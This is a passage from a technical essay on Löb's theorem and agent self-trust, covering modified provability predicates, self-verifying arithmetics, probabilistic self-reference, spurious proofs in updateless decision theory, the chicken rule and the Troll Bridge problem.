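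| An agent need not believe that it has its beliefs | The counterpart of □X → □□X for belief | Belief in its own consistency |
| Belief comes in degrees | Line 6, which becomes approximate | Approximate trust in its own probabilities |

### Proofs with no earlier disproof

The logician J. Barkley Rosser introduced a stricter notion of proof to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. As Visser (1989) describes it in *Peano's Smart Children*, a PA proof of X counts only if no proof of not-X has a smaller code number. Let □ᴿX be the sentence "X has a proof that counts".

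If PA is consistent, the extra condition never excludes anything, because no theorem has a disproof. PA cannot prove this, but it can prove things about □ᴿ that it cannot prove about □. Let X be 2 + 2 = 3, and let q be the number of a proof of ¬X. A proof of X counts only if its number is below q, since otherwise the disproof comes first. PA can verify that none of the finitely many numbers below q codes a proof of X. It therefore proves ¬□ᴿX, which implies □ᴿX → X.

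Viliam's confidence is justified for an agent that looks for an earlier disproof before it asserts anything, because PA can prove that such an agent will never assert 2 + 2 = 3. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, states the general rule that PA proves ¬□ᴿX whenever PA refutes X.

Since line 6 now holds for a false X, the derivation must fail somewhere else. Theorems still count as provable, because PA can check that no disproof comes before a given proof. By Löb's theorem, at least one of the other two conditions must therefore fail, and which of them fail depends on how the proofs are numbered. Claudio Bernardi, Franco Montagna and Toshiyasu Arai found versions in which □ᴿ(X → Y) and □ᴿX together imply □ᴿY. Arai also found versions in which □ᴿX implies □ᴿ□ᴿX, and David Guaspari and Solovay found some in which neither condition holds.

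Implication can fail when we join proofs. If X and X → Y both have proofs that count, we can join them into a proof of Y. But the joined proof has a larger number than either part, so a disproof of Y might come before it and keep it from counting. This never happens if PA is consistent, but PA cannot rule it out.

Keeping the other condition, □X → □□X, has an odd consequence, which follows from a theorem in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025). Suppose a predicate satisfies this condition, and PA proves of each sentence that it and its negation do not both count as provable. Then there are sentences X and Y such that PA proves X and Y equivalent but cannot prove that X counts as provable exactly when Y does. Weakening the condition to something like □X → □□□X does not help much, because PA still cannot prove ¬□⊥ if the predicate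 also respects equivalence and lets one combine two provable sentences with "and".

A proof of consistency for a modified predicate may also show very little. Kurahashi describes a predicate due to Andrzej Mostowski that counts every proof except those of one false sentence, 0 ≠ 0. PA trivially proves that no proof of 0 ≠ 0 counts, but this is no evidence about whether PA's other theorems are true. Rosser's predicate does better, since it excludes every sentence that PA refutes. But if PA were inconsistent, many false sentences would have a proof that came before any disproof, and those proofs would count.

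### Proofs from a consistent part of the axioms

Feferman, who extended Turing's ladder of systems, put the safeguard on the axioms instead of the conclusion. The axioms of PA can be listed in order of their code numbers. In Visser's description, a proof counts if the axioms in this list, up to the last one the proof uses, are consistent with each other. Let □ᶠX be the sentence "X has a proof of this kind".

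PA can prove that no contradiction has such a proof. The argument in *Second incompleteness theorem*, a survey of later research on Gödel's result, has two cases.

- If PA is consistent, no proof in PA ends in a contradiction, so none of the proofs that count does.
- If PA is inconsistent, go through the list to the first axiom that makes the axioms so far inconsistent. The proofs that count use only the axioms before it, and those are consistent.

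This predicate is easier to reason with than Rosser's. PA can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, so it can prove □ᶠX for each of its theorems X. Also, □ᶠX and □ᶠ(X → Y) together imply □ᶠY. If one proof uses the first 10 axioms and the other uses the first 20, the combined proof uses only the first 20, which are consistent.

The condition □ᶠX → □ᶠ□ᶠX fails. A finite check can confirm that a given string is a proof, but □ᶠX also means that some axioms are consistent, and PA cannot generally infer that such a claim is provable from its being true. Henk and Pakhomov take Feferman's example to show that Gödel's second theorem needs careful wording, because it does not hold for every formula that picks out the theorems of PA.

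Visser also describes Feferman's system as a procedure that corrects itself. The procedure lists the proofs of PA. When it reaches a proof of a contradiction, it finds the last axiom in the list of axioms which that proof used, crosses out every proof that relies on that axiom or a later one, and continues without them. A proof is stable if the procedure never crosses it out, and only stable proofs count. Someone who accepts PA but does not know that it is consistent can show that any particular proof is stable, but cannot show that all proofs are.

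Visser calls such systems the smart children of PA, since they have the same theorems as PA but come with a proof of their own consistency. PA proves that if PA is consistent, then □ᶠX and □X are equivalent for every X. An agent that could prove this equivalence without assuming consistency would have the ordinary consistency proof that Gödel ruled out.

### Montague's limit

Rosser's and Feferman's predicates give PA self-trust about sentences it already refutes. An agent that wants to approve a successor needs self-trust about sentences that neither has yet proved or refuted. In 1963 Richard Montague showed that no predicate that applies to every theorem can provide self-trust about every sentence.

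Let N be any predicate of sentences, and write NX for "X has property N". Suppose a system proves NX → X for every X, and proves NX whenever it proves X.

1. M ↔ ¬NM. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence M.
2. NM → M. This is self-trust about M.
3. ¬NM. By lines 2 and 1, NM implies its own negation.
4. M, from lines 3 and 1.
5. NM, because the system has just proved M.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The proof never distributes N over an implication and never infers NNX from NX, so changing those two conditions cannot help. PA proves □ᴿX and □ᶠX for each of its theorems X, so for each of these two predicates there is a sentence for which PA cannot prove self-trust. The same limit applies to Weaver's predicate "is assertible".

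### Proving consistency one case at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) keeps the ordinary □ and changes what counts as proving a general claim. He argues that ¬□⊥ is stronger than what people mean by consistency. In PA, "for every number" also covers the extra elements of nonstandard number systems, and none of these codes a real proof. He therefore replaces ¬□⊥ with an infinite list of claims: 0 is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the number of such a proof, and so on.

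Artemov counts the whole list as proved if there is a program that turns any n into a PA proof of the claim about n, and a PA proof that the program always succeeds. He constructs both, using the formulas that define truth for sentences of limited complexity. He concludes that PA can verify its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves.

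The formal part of this achievement is easy, as Artemov's example of a bad program shows. Given n, the program checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the program writes out the check as a proof. If n does, PA is inconsistent, and the program derives the required claim from the contradiction. PA proves that this program always succeeds, but the program would succeed even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring a sound informal argument behind the formal one, so the reassurance comes mostly from the informal argument.

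As with trust in short proofs, PA can prove each case but not the general statement, and Artemov agrees that PA does not prove ¬□⊥. An agent could use his method to approve any particular proof it already has, but not to approve in advance all the proofs its successor might find.

### Arithmetic in which numbers may run out

The diagonal lemma lets us write an axiom that states "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence", but adding it to PA produces a contradiction. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) looked for arithmetics weak enough to stay consistent when such an axiom is added.

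His systems replace addition and multiplication with operations that never give a result larger than their inputs, such as subtraction and division. They can still state that z is the product of x and y, and prove that the order of x and y makes no difference. They can also prove translations of all the Π₁ theorems of PA, but they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

One of these systems does not even prove that every number has a successor. In return, it has an axiom of self-trust for each sentence X, which amounts to this:

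if X has a proof that names no number above i, and i + 1 exists, then X holds when its variables range only over the numbers from 0 to i.

Willard's proof that this system is consistent is surprisingly simple.

1. Suppose some of the self-trust axioms are false, and take the smallest i for which one fails. Then some X has a proof but is false in the small world that contains only the numbers from 0 to i.
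2. The proof of X must use an axiom that is false in this world. It cannot be one of the ordinary axioms, because these make claims about all numbers using operations that never lead out of the small world. If they are true of all the natural numbers, they are true there as well.
3. So a self-trust axiom fails inside the small world. It can only fail for some j with j + 1 still in that world, which means that j is smaller than i. This contradicts the choice of i.

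All the axioms are therefore true of the natural numbers, as long as the Π₁ theorems taken over from PA are true.

The axiom "every number has a successor" would break this proof, because the axiom is false in every world that stops at i. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, reports that the combined work of Pudlák, Solovay and others shows that no natural system with that axiom can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, so no other proof could replace this one.

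Willard's other systems keep addition but prove only a weaker form of consistency, that no tableau proof leads to 0 = 1. A tableau proof assumes the negation of its conclusion and takes it apart until every case contains a contradiction. It cannot use modus ponens to build on lemmas, so it may be much longer than an ordinary proof. Most systems that also guarantee that any two numbers have a product cannot prove even this kind of consistency. Multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Doubling a number k times adds k binary digits, while squaring it k times multiplies the number of digits by about 2ᵏ.

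These restrictions severely limit the mathematics a system can prove. A system that cannot prove that every number has a successor cannot prove that there are infinitely many primes, since that would imply that there is no last number. A system that can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product, cannot prove that every number has a square, because products can be calculated from sums and squares. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives another example, a set theory whose arithmetic also treats sums and products as relations that may have no result.

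Even without successor, Willard's system has only partial self-trust. It can prove □X → X when X states that some number passes a finite check, including when X is 0 = 1. If it proved Goldbach's conjecture, it could infer from that proof's existence only that the conjecture holds up to x for every x such that x + 2 exists. Willard shows that no consistent system that proves the Π₁ theorems of PA in this form can have full self-trust about all such sentences, whether or not it guarantees successors.

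### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Philosophers and game theorists often describe an agent with a logic of belief, in which BX means that the agent believes X, and a logic of knowledge, in which KX means that it knows X. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the usual logics fail if the agent can think about self-referential sentences. The standard logic of belief requires that the agent's beliefs are consistent, and that if it believes X, it believes that it believes X. The second requirement corresponds to □X → □□X, so Löb's theorem applies, and an agent that believes its beliefs are consistent ends up believing a contradiction.

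Ahrenbach's repair is to drop that requirement for both belief and knowledge, so his agent may know X without knowing that it knows X. He also drops the axiom that an agent always knows what it does not know, because it would bring the first requirement back. As a replacement, he adds an axiom called Reasonable Belief: if the agent believes X, it does not believe that it fails to know X. If the agent were more confident and believed that it knew whatever it believed, Löb's theorem would again be derivable. A second, weaker logic requires only that an agent that believes X does not know that it fails to know X.

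The drawback is that the agent cannot rely on recognizing its own beliefs, so it has more trouble planning around what it will later conclude. A more serious problem is that both logics keep the axiom KX → X and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. These are the two assumptions in Montague's proof, so the sentence "I do not know this sentence" produces a contradiction in five lines. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as long as nobody adds such sentences, but he insists that a logic for humanlike agents has to allow them.

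The axioms for belief alone are less of a problem. Kogure and Kurahashi report that some of Rosser's predicates obey exactly the logic in which beliefs are closed under implication, are consistent and include every theorem. An agent could therefore have such beliefs and still consider self-referential sentences, as long as it gave up either KX → X or the rule that it knows every theorem.

### Degrees of belief

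Montague's proof treats N as a property that a sentence either has or lacks. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász instead considered a function P that gives every sentence a probability, in a language that can also talk about P. They required that for every sentence X and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(X) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(X) < b".

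They proved that some P satisfies this requirement, respects ordinary logic and gives probability 1 to a chosen set of consistent axioms. The requirement must use "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". Let Q be a sentence equivalent to "P(Q) < 1", the graded version of Montague's M. If P(Q) were below 1, then P would give probability 1 to "P(Q) < 1", and so to Q, which is a contradiction. Hence P(Q) = 1, and P gives probability 1 to the false sentence "P(Q) < 1". But P also gives probability 1 to the claim that P(Q) exceeds 0.9, and likewise for 0.99 and every other fraction below 1, so the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

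No program can compute such a P, because P would give probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, and no program can separate those two sets. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and others, describes a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them day by day. The program treats the probabilities as prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

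The paper proves a form of self-trust for this program. Given that its probability for X on some later day will be above p, its probability for X today is at least about p. As the days pass and n grows with them, its probability that PA has no contradiction within n symbols approaches 1. Its probability that PA has no contradiction at all settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that claim. These guarantees hold in the limit and do not specify how long the program must run before its answers are reliable. They also do not cover everything an agent needs, since probabilistic agents, too, face the bridge problem, which concerns proofs about their own actions.

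Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study reasoning that is looser than proof. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns its best guess at the statement's probability. It treats two events as unrelated until an argument connects them. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether n is prime is unrelated to whether n + 2 is prime, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. Known connections between the two events raise this estimate by about 30 percent.

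An estimator could not claim that everything it is certain of is true. The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone points out that one number in each pair is even. The estimator might still trust itself in a weaker sense, by expecting further arguments to improve its estimates on the whole. One can hope that Löb's theorem does not rule this out, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but none of the six is a form of self-trust. They know of no estimator that has all six, and they expect that a valid argument will sometimes make even a good estimator's estimate worse.

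## Fifth view: an agent should commit to defy proofs about its own actions

When X is a claim about what an agent will do, □X → X can hold because the agent acts on what it proves. PA can prove this implication from the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X. The agent then makes X true, even if doing so is a bad idea, so PA has not proved anything false.

The standard model of such an agent is due to Vladimir Slepnev, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes it in detail. UDT is short for updateless decision theory. The agent is a program A, and the world is another program U, which runs A and pays out an amount that depends on A's action. A knows the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a PA proof of a sentence of the form

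if A does a, then U pays u,

and then takes the action with the highest u. To avoid endless searches, the model gives A an oracle that answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence.

Treating its own output as an unknown helps a program when the world contains copies of it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor works by running A, PA proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. A finds both proofs, so it takes one box.

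The weakness is in the words "if ... then", because a conditional with a false first part counts as true, as the exchange about 2 + 2 = 3 showed. If A can prove that it will not do a, it can also prove that doing a would yield whatever amount we choose.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose A can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. PA proves that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10. But A records only the first payoff the oracle confirms for each bill. For the $5 bill it asks about $5 first, and for the $10 bill it happens to ask about $0 first. Let F be the sentence "A takes the $5".

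1. Suppose □F.
2. Then PA also proves that A does not take the $10.
3. PA therefore proves "if A takes the $10, it gets $0", because it refutes the first part.
4. A asks about $0 first, so it records $0 for the $10 bill. It records $5 for the $5 bill.
5. A takes the $5, so F holds.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, and since PA is sound, A takes the $5.

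The proof that taking the $10 pays $0 is spurious. It is valid, but its conclusion is true only because finding the proof stops A from taking the $10. The soundness of PA made a rule safe in the earlier sections, but here it guarantees the bad choice, because whatever PA proves about A's action comes true.

The argument requires PA to prove the order in which A runs its checks. Without that condition, Benson-Tilsen notes, one could prove in the same way that A takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. He works out what A does for every search order and finds that A's choice depends only on the true payoffs, the first payoff it checks for each action, and how it breaks ties. For example, if A checks $0 first for both bills, it takes whichever bill its tie-breaking rule favours.

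### A malicious proof searcher

An agent can also get its proofs from somewhere else. The 2012 LessWrong post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks every proof it receives and still loses money. The world U pays 5 if A outputs 1, and 10 otherwise. A receives a proof as input. If it is a valid proof of a sentence of the form

if A outputs a, then U pays u, and if A does not output a, then U pays at most u,

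A outputs a. Otherwise, A solves the problem by its own means.

The proof has to be about what A does when it receives that proof, but a proof cannot contain its own full text. The post therefore adds a program Q that produces the proof, and the sentences refer to A's output when its input comes from Q. Let X be the sentence "if A outputs 1, then U returns 5, and if A does not output 1, then U returns at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves X.

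1. Suppose □X. Then Q finds a proof of X and passes it to A.
2. A checks the proof, finds it valid and outputs 1.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its first part is false.
4. So □X → X, and PA can prove this by examining the three programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof, and A accepts 5 when it could have had 10. The post concludes that an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead it to take arbitrary actions.

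One commenter asked whether the proof system must be unsound, then saw that it need not be, since A makes the second half of X true by outputting 1. Another argued that the danger arises because Q ignores every proof except the one it is looking for and A acts on whatever Q finds. A third objected that A does not really follow updateless decision theory, which is supposed to compare what would happen under different choices. On this view, the proof shows only that A will output 1, without comparing 1 with a real alternative. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how a program should make that comparison.

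Commenters also proposed two repairs. The first was to hide A's source code from A and treat A's output as an unknown quantity. But A then needs another way to recognize where its output affects the world, which is easy only if the problem description already marks those places.

The second was to give A a small chance of acting at random, so that nobody could prove it won't take a particular action. The post's author replied that this causes trouble when the world contains copies of A. If the copies share one source of randomness, A can learn from the problem description where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself. If their sources are independent, A can't learn anything from its own random choices about what the copies do.

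A searcher can also produce a spurious proof even if nobody designed it to. Suppose U has to finish a long computation before it pays the 10. An ordinary proof that the other action is better has to follow that computation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads A to the right action for a bad reason, and testing A's behaviour would not reveal the fault.

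### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's repair adds a step at the start of A's program. Before A looks for payoffs, it asks the oracle about each action a in turn, checking whether PA proves that A does not do a. If the answer is yes, A does a at once. This is the chicken rule, which its inventors called "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose PA is sound. If PA proved that A does not take some action, the rule would make A take an action that PA had proved it does not take, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore has no such proof for any action. This also means that A finds no wrong payoffs. For example, PA proves that taking the $10 pays $10, so if it also proved that taking the $10 pays $0, it would prove that A does not take the $10. A therefore finds the right payoff for each bill and takes the $10. The derivation of F now fails at line 4, because a proof that A takes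 the $5 would make A take the $10.

The rule is a precommitment that a sound agent never has to carry out. A reader of a later article on spurious proofs found it incoherent, because if a proof about your action is valid, you will take that action and cannot defy the proof. That is true of any proof that exists, but the rule changes A's program, and which proofs exist depends on what the program would do if it found one.

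The drawback is that A cannot foresee its own choices. With two actions, a proof that A takes one is also a proof that it does not take the other, and the rule excludes both kinds of proof. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The clause never takes effect, so deleting it might look like a harmless simplification, but without it the agent is open to spurious proofs again.

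Despite these doubts, Benson-Tilsen's main result supports the rule. An agent can get the same protection from its search order by first asking about an impossibly high payoff for every action. The oracle would confirm such a payoff only if PA proved that A does not take the action, and A would then take an action that PA had proved it does not take. Benson-Tilsen proves that if we know only the possible actions and payoffs, starting with the highest payoff, or an even higher one, is the only search order that guarantees the best result. He regards this as slight evidence that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to give up some self-knowledge.

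### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule blocks one use of Löb's theorem but allows another. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, this means the troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth +10 and being blown up −10. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worth 0.

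The agent asks the oracle four questions in order: whether PA proves that crossing yields +10, that not crossing yields +10, that crossing yields 0, and that not crossing yields 0. It acts on the first "yes", and if there is none, it does not cross. The chicken rule is built in because the agent asks about the highest payoff first. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, it would also prove that crossing yields +10, and the agent would cross.

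Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose □D, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays +10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. By line 1, PA also proves that crossing pays −10. No action has two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA therefore proves that crossing pays +10, since it refutes the first part of that conditional. PA can verify that it has this proof and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
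5. By lines 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So □D → D, without any suppositions.
7. D, by Löb's theorem.

The agent concludes that crossing yields −10 and not crossing yields 0, so it does not cross. But if PA is consistent, the bridge was safe, and a program that crossed without proving anything would have scored +10.

Demski's presentation applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not allowed in general, for the same reason that (□C → C) → C is not a theorem. The version above avoids the problem by dropping both suppositions at line 6. It also never assumes that PA is consistent.

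Demski finds the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up crazy, but he does not object to its refusal to cross. An agent that needs a proof before it acts cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. It ought to be unsure, but it reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by walking across a bridge.

The certainty comes from the situations the agent considers when it supposes that it crosses. The chicken rule ensures that PA cannot rule out crossing. But the only number systems that satisfy PA's axioms and in which the agent crosses are nonstandard ones, where the false sentence □⊥ holds, as in the earlier example of PA with □⊥ as an extra axiom. So when the agent considers crossing, it reasons about a world in which its own logic is inconsistent. It gets no sign of this, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, as it does for the two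 bills.

A stronger system solves this particular problem. PA + Con(PA) proves that crossing yields +10, so an agent that uses it will cross. But if the troll checks the consistency of PA + Con(PA) instead, the argument applies again.

The argument also depends on details of the agent's program. A commenter noted that it fails if the agent crosses by default when the oracle answers "no" every time. Demski answered that the troll can treat crossing by default as another dumb reason. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it still concludes by a circular argument that the bridge would blow up.

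### Weighing the risk

Demski's second version shows that reasoning with probabilities does not solve the problem for an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the action. Such an agent cannot justify crossing by admitting a small chance that its logic is unsound and weighing that against the benefit.

The usual objection to evidential decision theory is the smoking lesion, a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an evidential agent refuses to smoke, although refusing does not protect it. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion.

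The agent assigns probability 0 to whatever PA refutes and probability 1 to whatever PA proves. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it does not cross. These two clauses are the chicken rule again, and they also keep the agent from calculating an expected value conditional on an action it considers impossible. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the higher expected value and does not cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing is 0.

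1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of what PA proves. If its probability of crossing is above 0, crossing therefore has an expected value of −10, which is lower than the 0 for not crossing.
3. So the agent can only have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

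The agent would refuse to cross even if being blown up meant a loss of only 0.000001. The possible gain is ten million times that loss, so an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it thought the chance of an explosion was above about 99.99999 percent. This agent never weighs the risk, because the proof has already made it certain that crossing leads to an explosion. Demski therefore sees the agent's reasoning as leading to a plain mistake about what to do, as well as being strange.

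### Exploring and learning

Perhaps the agent should just try the bridge and see. Many learning programs explore, which means that they occasionally take a random action to find out what happens. Demski argues that exploration is close to the chicken rule, and connects them by small changes:

- take an action if you prove that you will not take it;
- take an action if your probability of taking it is 0;
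- take an action if your probability of taking it is below some small number;
- take an action at random with some small probability.

Each rule keeps every action possible so that the agent has some basis for judging each one. The troll can therefore count crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason too. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10 in a certain round, and the agent crosses in that round. Crossing did not have the higher expected value, so the agent crossed either at random or because its probability of crossing was 0. The bridge blows up in both cases. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

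An agent that uses logical induction, the method of pricing sentences in a market, does not know all the consequences of its axioms at first. According to Demski, it may cross successfully for a long time, collecting +10 each round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. He leaves out the proof of this claim. In another discussion, a sceptic asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Someone replied that if prices jump to 100 percent as soon as a sentence is proved, that trader would lose everything at once, but agreed that the argument should be checked more thoroughly.

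Whether a program that learns only from rewards will cross depends on its initial expectations. The troll can discourage it by punishing its random crossings, but a program that starts out optimistic enough will cross deliberately, get +10 and keep crossing. The logical agents refuse to cross once they have found the proof, regardless of what they expected at first.

### Is refusing to cross sane?

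Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. By this reasoning, it would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should stay off it.

Demski agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compared it to a bad way of playing chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she decides against a winning move. She should instead work out what a move leads to before judging it, without assuming that making it would mean she is a poor player.

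The reader answered that the player's reflection can be sensible. If her skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move is evidence that today is a bad day. Demski conceded this but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because she expects to play badly after making it. He also accepted that the proof-using agent might be reasoning sensibly, because it can never prove the bridge safe, which is an independent reason to stay off it. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, since it is allowed to take risks. I find this distinction convincing. It makes the probabilistic version the real test, and a defence of the proof-based version does not carry over to it.

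Another reply is that the argument works only for agents with unlimited powers of proof. One commenter considered two readings of □. If it means provability in PA, a limited agent might cross because it has not found the proof that crossing is bad, so line 2 of the probabilistic argument fails. If it means "this agent's search finds a proof", the search covers only finitely many proofs, and Löb's theorem seems not to apply. Demski answered by citing the bounded version of the theorem, but added that a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

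Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* supports Demski's answer more directly. In its earlier form of the problem, the first action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while the second always yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if it proves that this yields 10. If its search covers only proofs of at most n symbols, PA can prove in about log n symbols that the first action yields 0. A large search therefore includes this proof, but it contains no proof that the first action yields 10.

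### Separating consequences from conditionals

If refusing to cross is a mistake, the agent may be wrong to treat "if I cross, then ..." as a statement of what would happen if it crossed. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent's conditionals are right for an onlooker but not for the agent. An onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed, and run away. The agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

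Eisenstat makes the same diagnosis. The proof reasons from the agent's action back to the search that produced it, and from there to the inconsistency of PA. The logic is valid, but it runs from effect to cause, since the search causes the action. The standard remedy in causal models is to cut the links between an event and its causes before asking what the event would lead to. Nobody has found an equally good way to cut the links between a mathematical fact and the facts that imply it. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, studies two candidates, one based on causal graphs and one on proof search. A counterpossible is a claim about what would follow from something logically impossible, such as a fixed program giving a different output from the one it gives.

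The title of Eisenstat's counterexample refers to a more modest proposal by Garrabrant. If PA proves both "if φ, then ψ" and "if φ, then not ψ", and the first proof is much shorter, then ψ should count as what would happen if φ were true. This would deal with many spurious proofs, which tend to be longer because they depend on proving what the agent will do. But in Eisenstat's example, the short proof is the one showing that the first action has a payoff of 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports that Fallenstein pointed to another counterexample, and that Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a revised version of the conjecture, based on a notion of distance between sentences.

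In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that crosses the bridge and still believes everything it proves. An agent could avoid the Löbian proof by being slightly uncertain of what it has proved, but Demski considers this unprincipled, because an apparent improvement in the agent's reasoning would then make its decisions much worse. Eisenstat had offered Troll Bridge as an argument for any decision theory that keeps expectations about actions separate from logical implication. Demski was sceptical of this for a long time, but came to favour expectations learned from experience, which have to match what happens whenever the agent actually takes the action. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can then expect +10 from crossing, whatever its logic implies about crossing.

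A critic of this idea found it disturbing that an agent could prove that crossing yields −10 and still expect more. Demski accepted this consequence. An agent whose expectations about actions always follow logical implication will refuse to cross in Troll Bridge, so anyone who insists on such expectations has to accept the refusal. He added that an agent that works as intended never finds a proof that crossing yields −10, because the Löbian argument holds only if the proof would deter the agent. So, as with the chicken rule, the agent is only willing to disagree with a proof that does not exist.

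### Choosing a policy in advance

The chicken rule is a policy the designer fixes before the agent starts searching for proofs. A more general proposal lets the agent choose its own policies early. In Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, as Benson-Tilsen describes it, the agent calculates the expected payoff of each policy conditional on its program always following that policy, then picks the policy with the highest expected payoff.

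This is not enough alone, because a proof that the program does not follow some policy causes the same trouble as a proof that it does not take some action. The agent also has to make its choice before it finds the proofs that would mislead it. One suggestion is that an agent using logical induction should choose a policy with its beliefs from an earlier stage of the calculation, and let that policy determine how it uses whatever it proves later. A parameter sets how early it does this. An agent that has not yet found the Löbian proof could decide that crossing is a good bet and that it will cross even if it later proves that crossing is bad. Line 2 of the probabilistic argument would then fail, since the proof would no longer deter the agent. Whether the bridge holds depends on whether the troll regards such an early decision as a good reason.

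The difficulty is choosing the right moment. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that an agent should stop thinking when it notices that a line of thought is dangerous, or return to an earlier state and take a different path. Demski answered that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are often poor because the calculation has barely begun. An agent that mistakenly judges a line of thought harmful also has no way to correct itself. Returning to an earlier state can fail too. Suppose someone rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realized that this arrangement exists. An agent that realizes this and then erases the thought can still be punished, and no longer knows how to avoid it.

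Choosing policies in advance might also answer Benson-Tilsen's doubt about whether an agent would keep the chicken rule, since an agent that approved the rule before searching for proofs would have no later occasion to reconsider it. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues concern this kind of stability but do not cover agents that search for proofs about their own actions, so they do not settle whether Slepnev's agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code.

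## Sixth view: self-fulfilling proofs can be put to use

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5 because the agent acts on the proof. The same mechanism can have a good result if the proven statement is worth making true. The standard example is cooperation between programs that read each other's code.

### Two FairBots

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect in a single round, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

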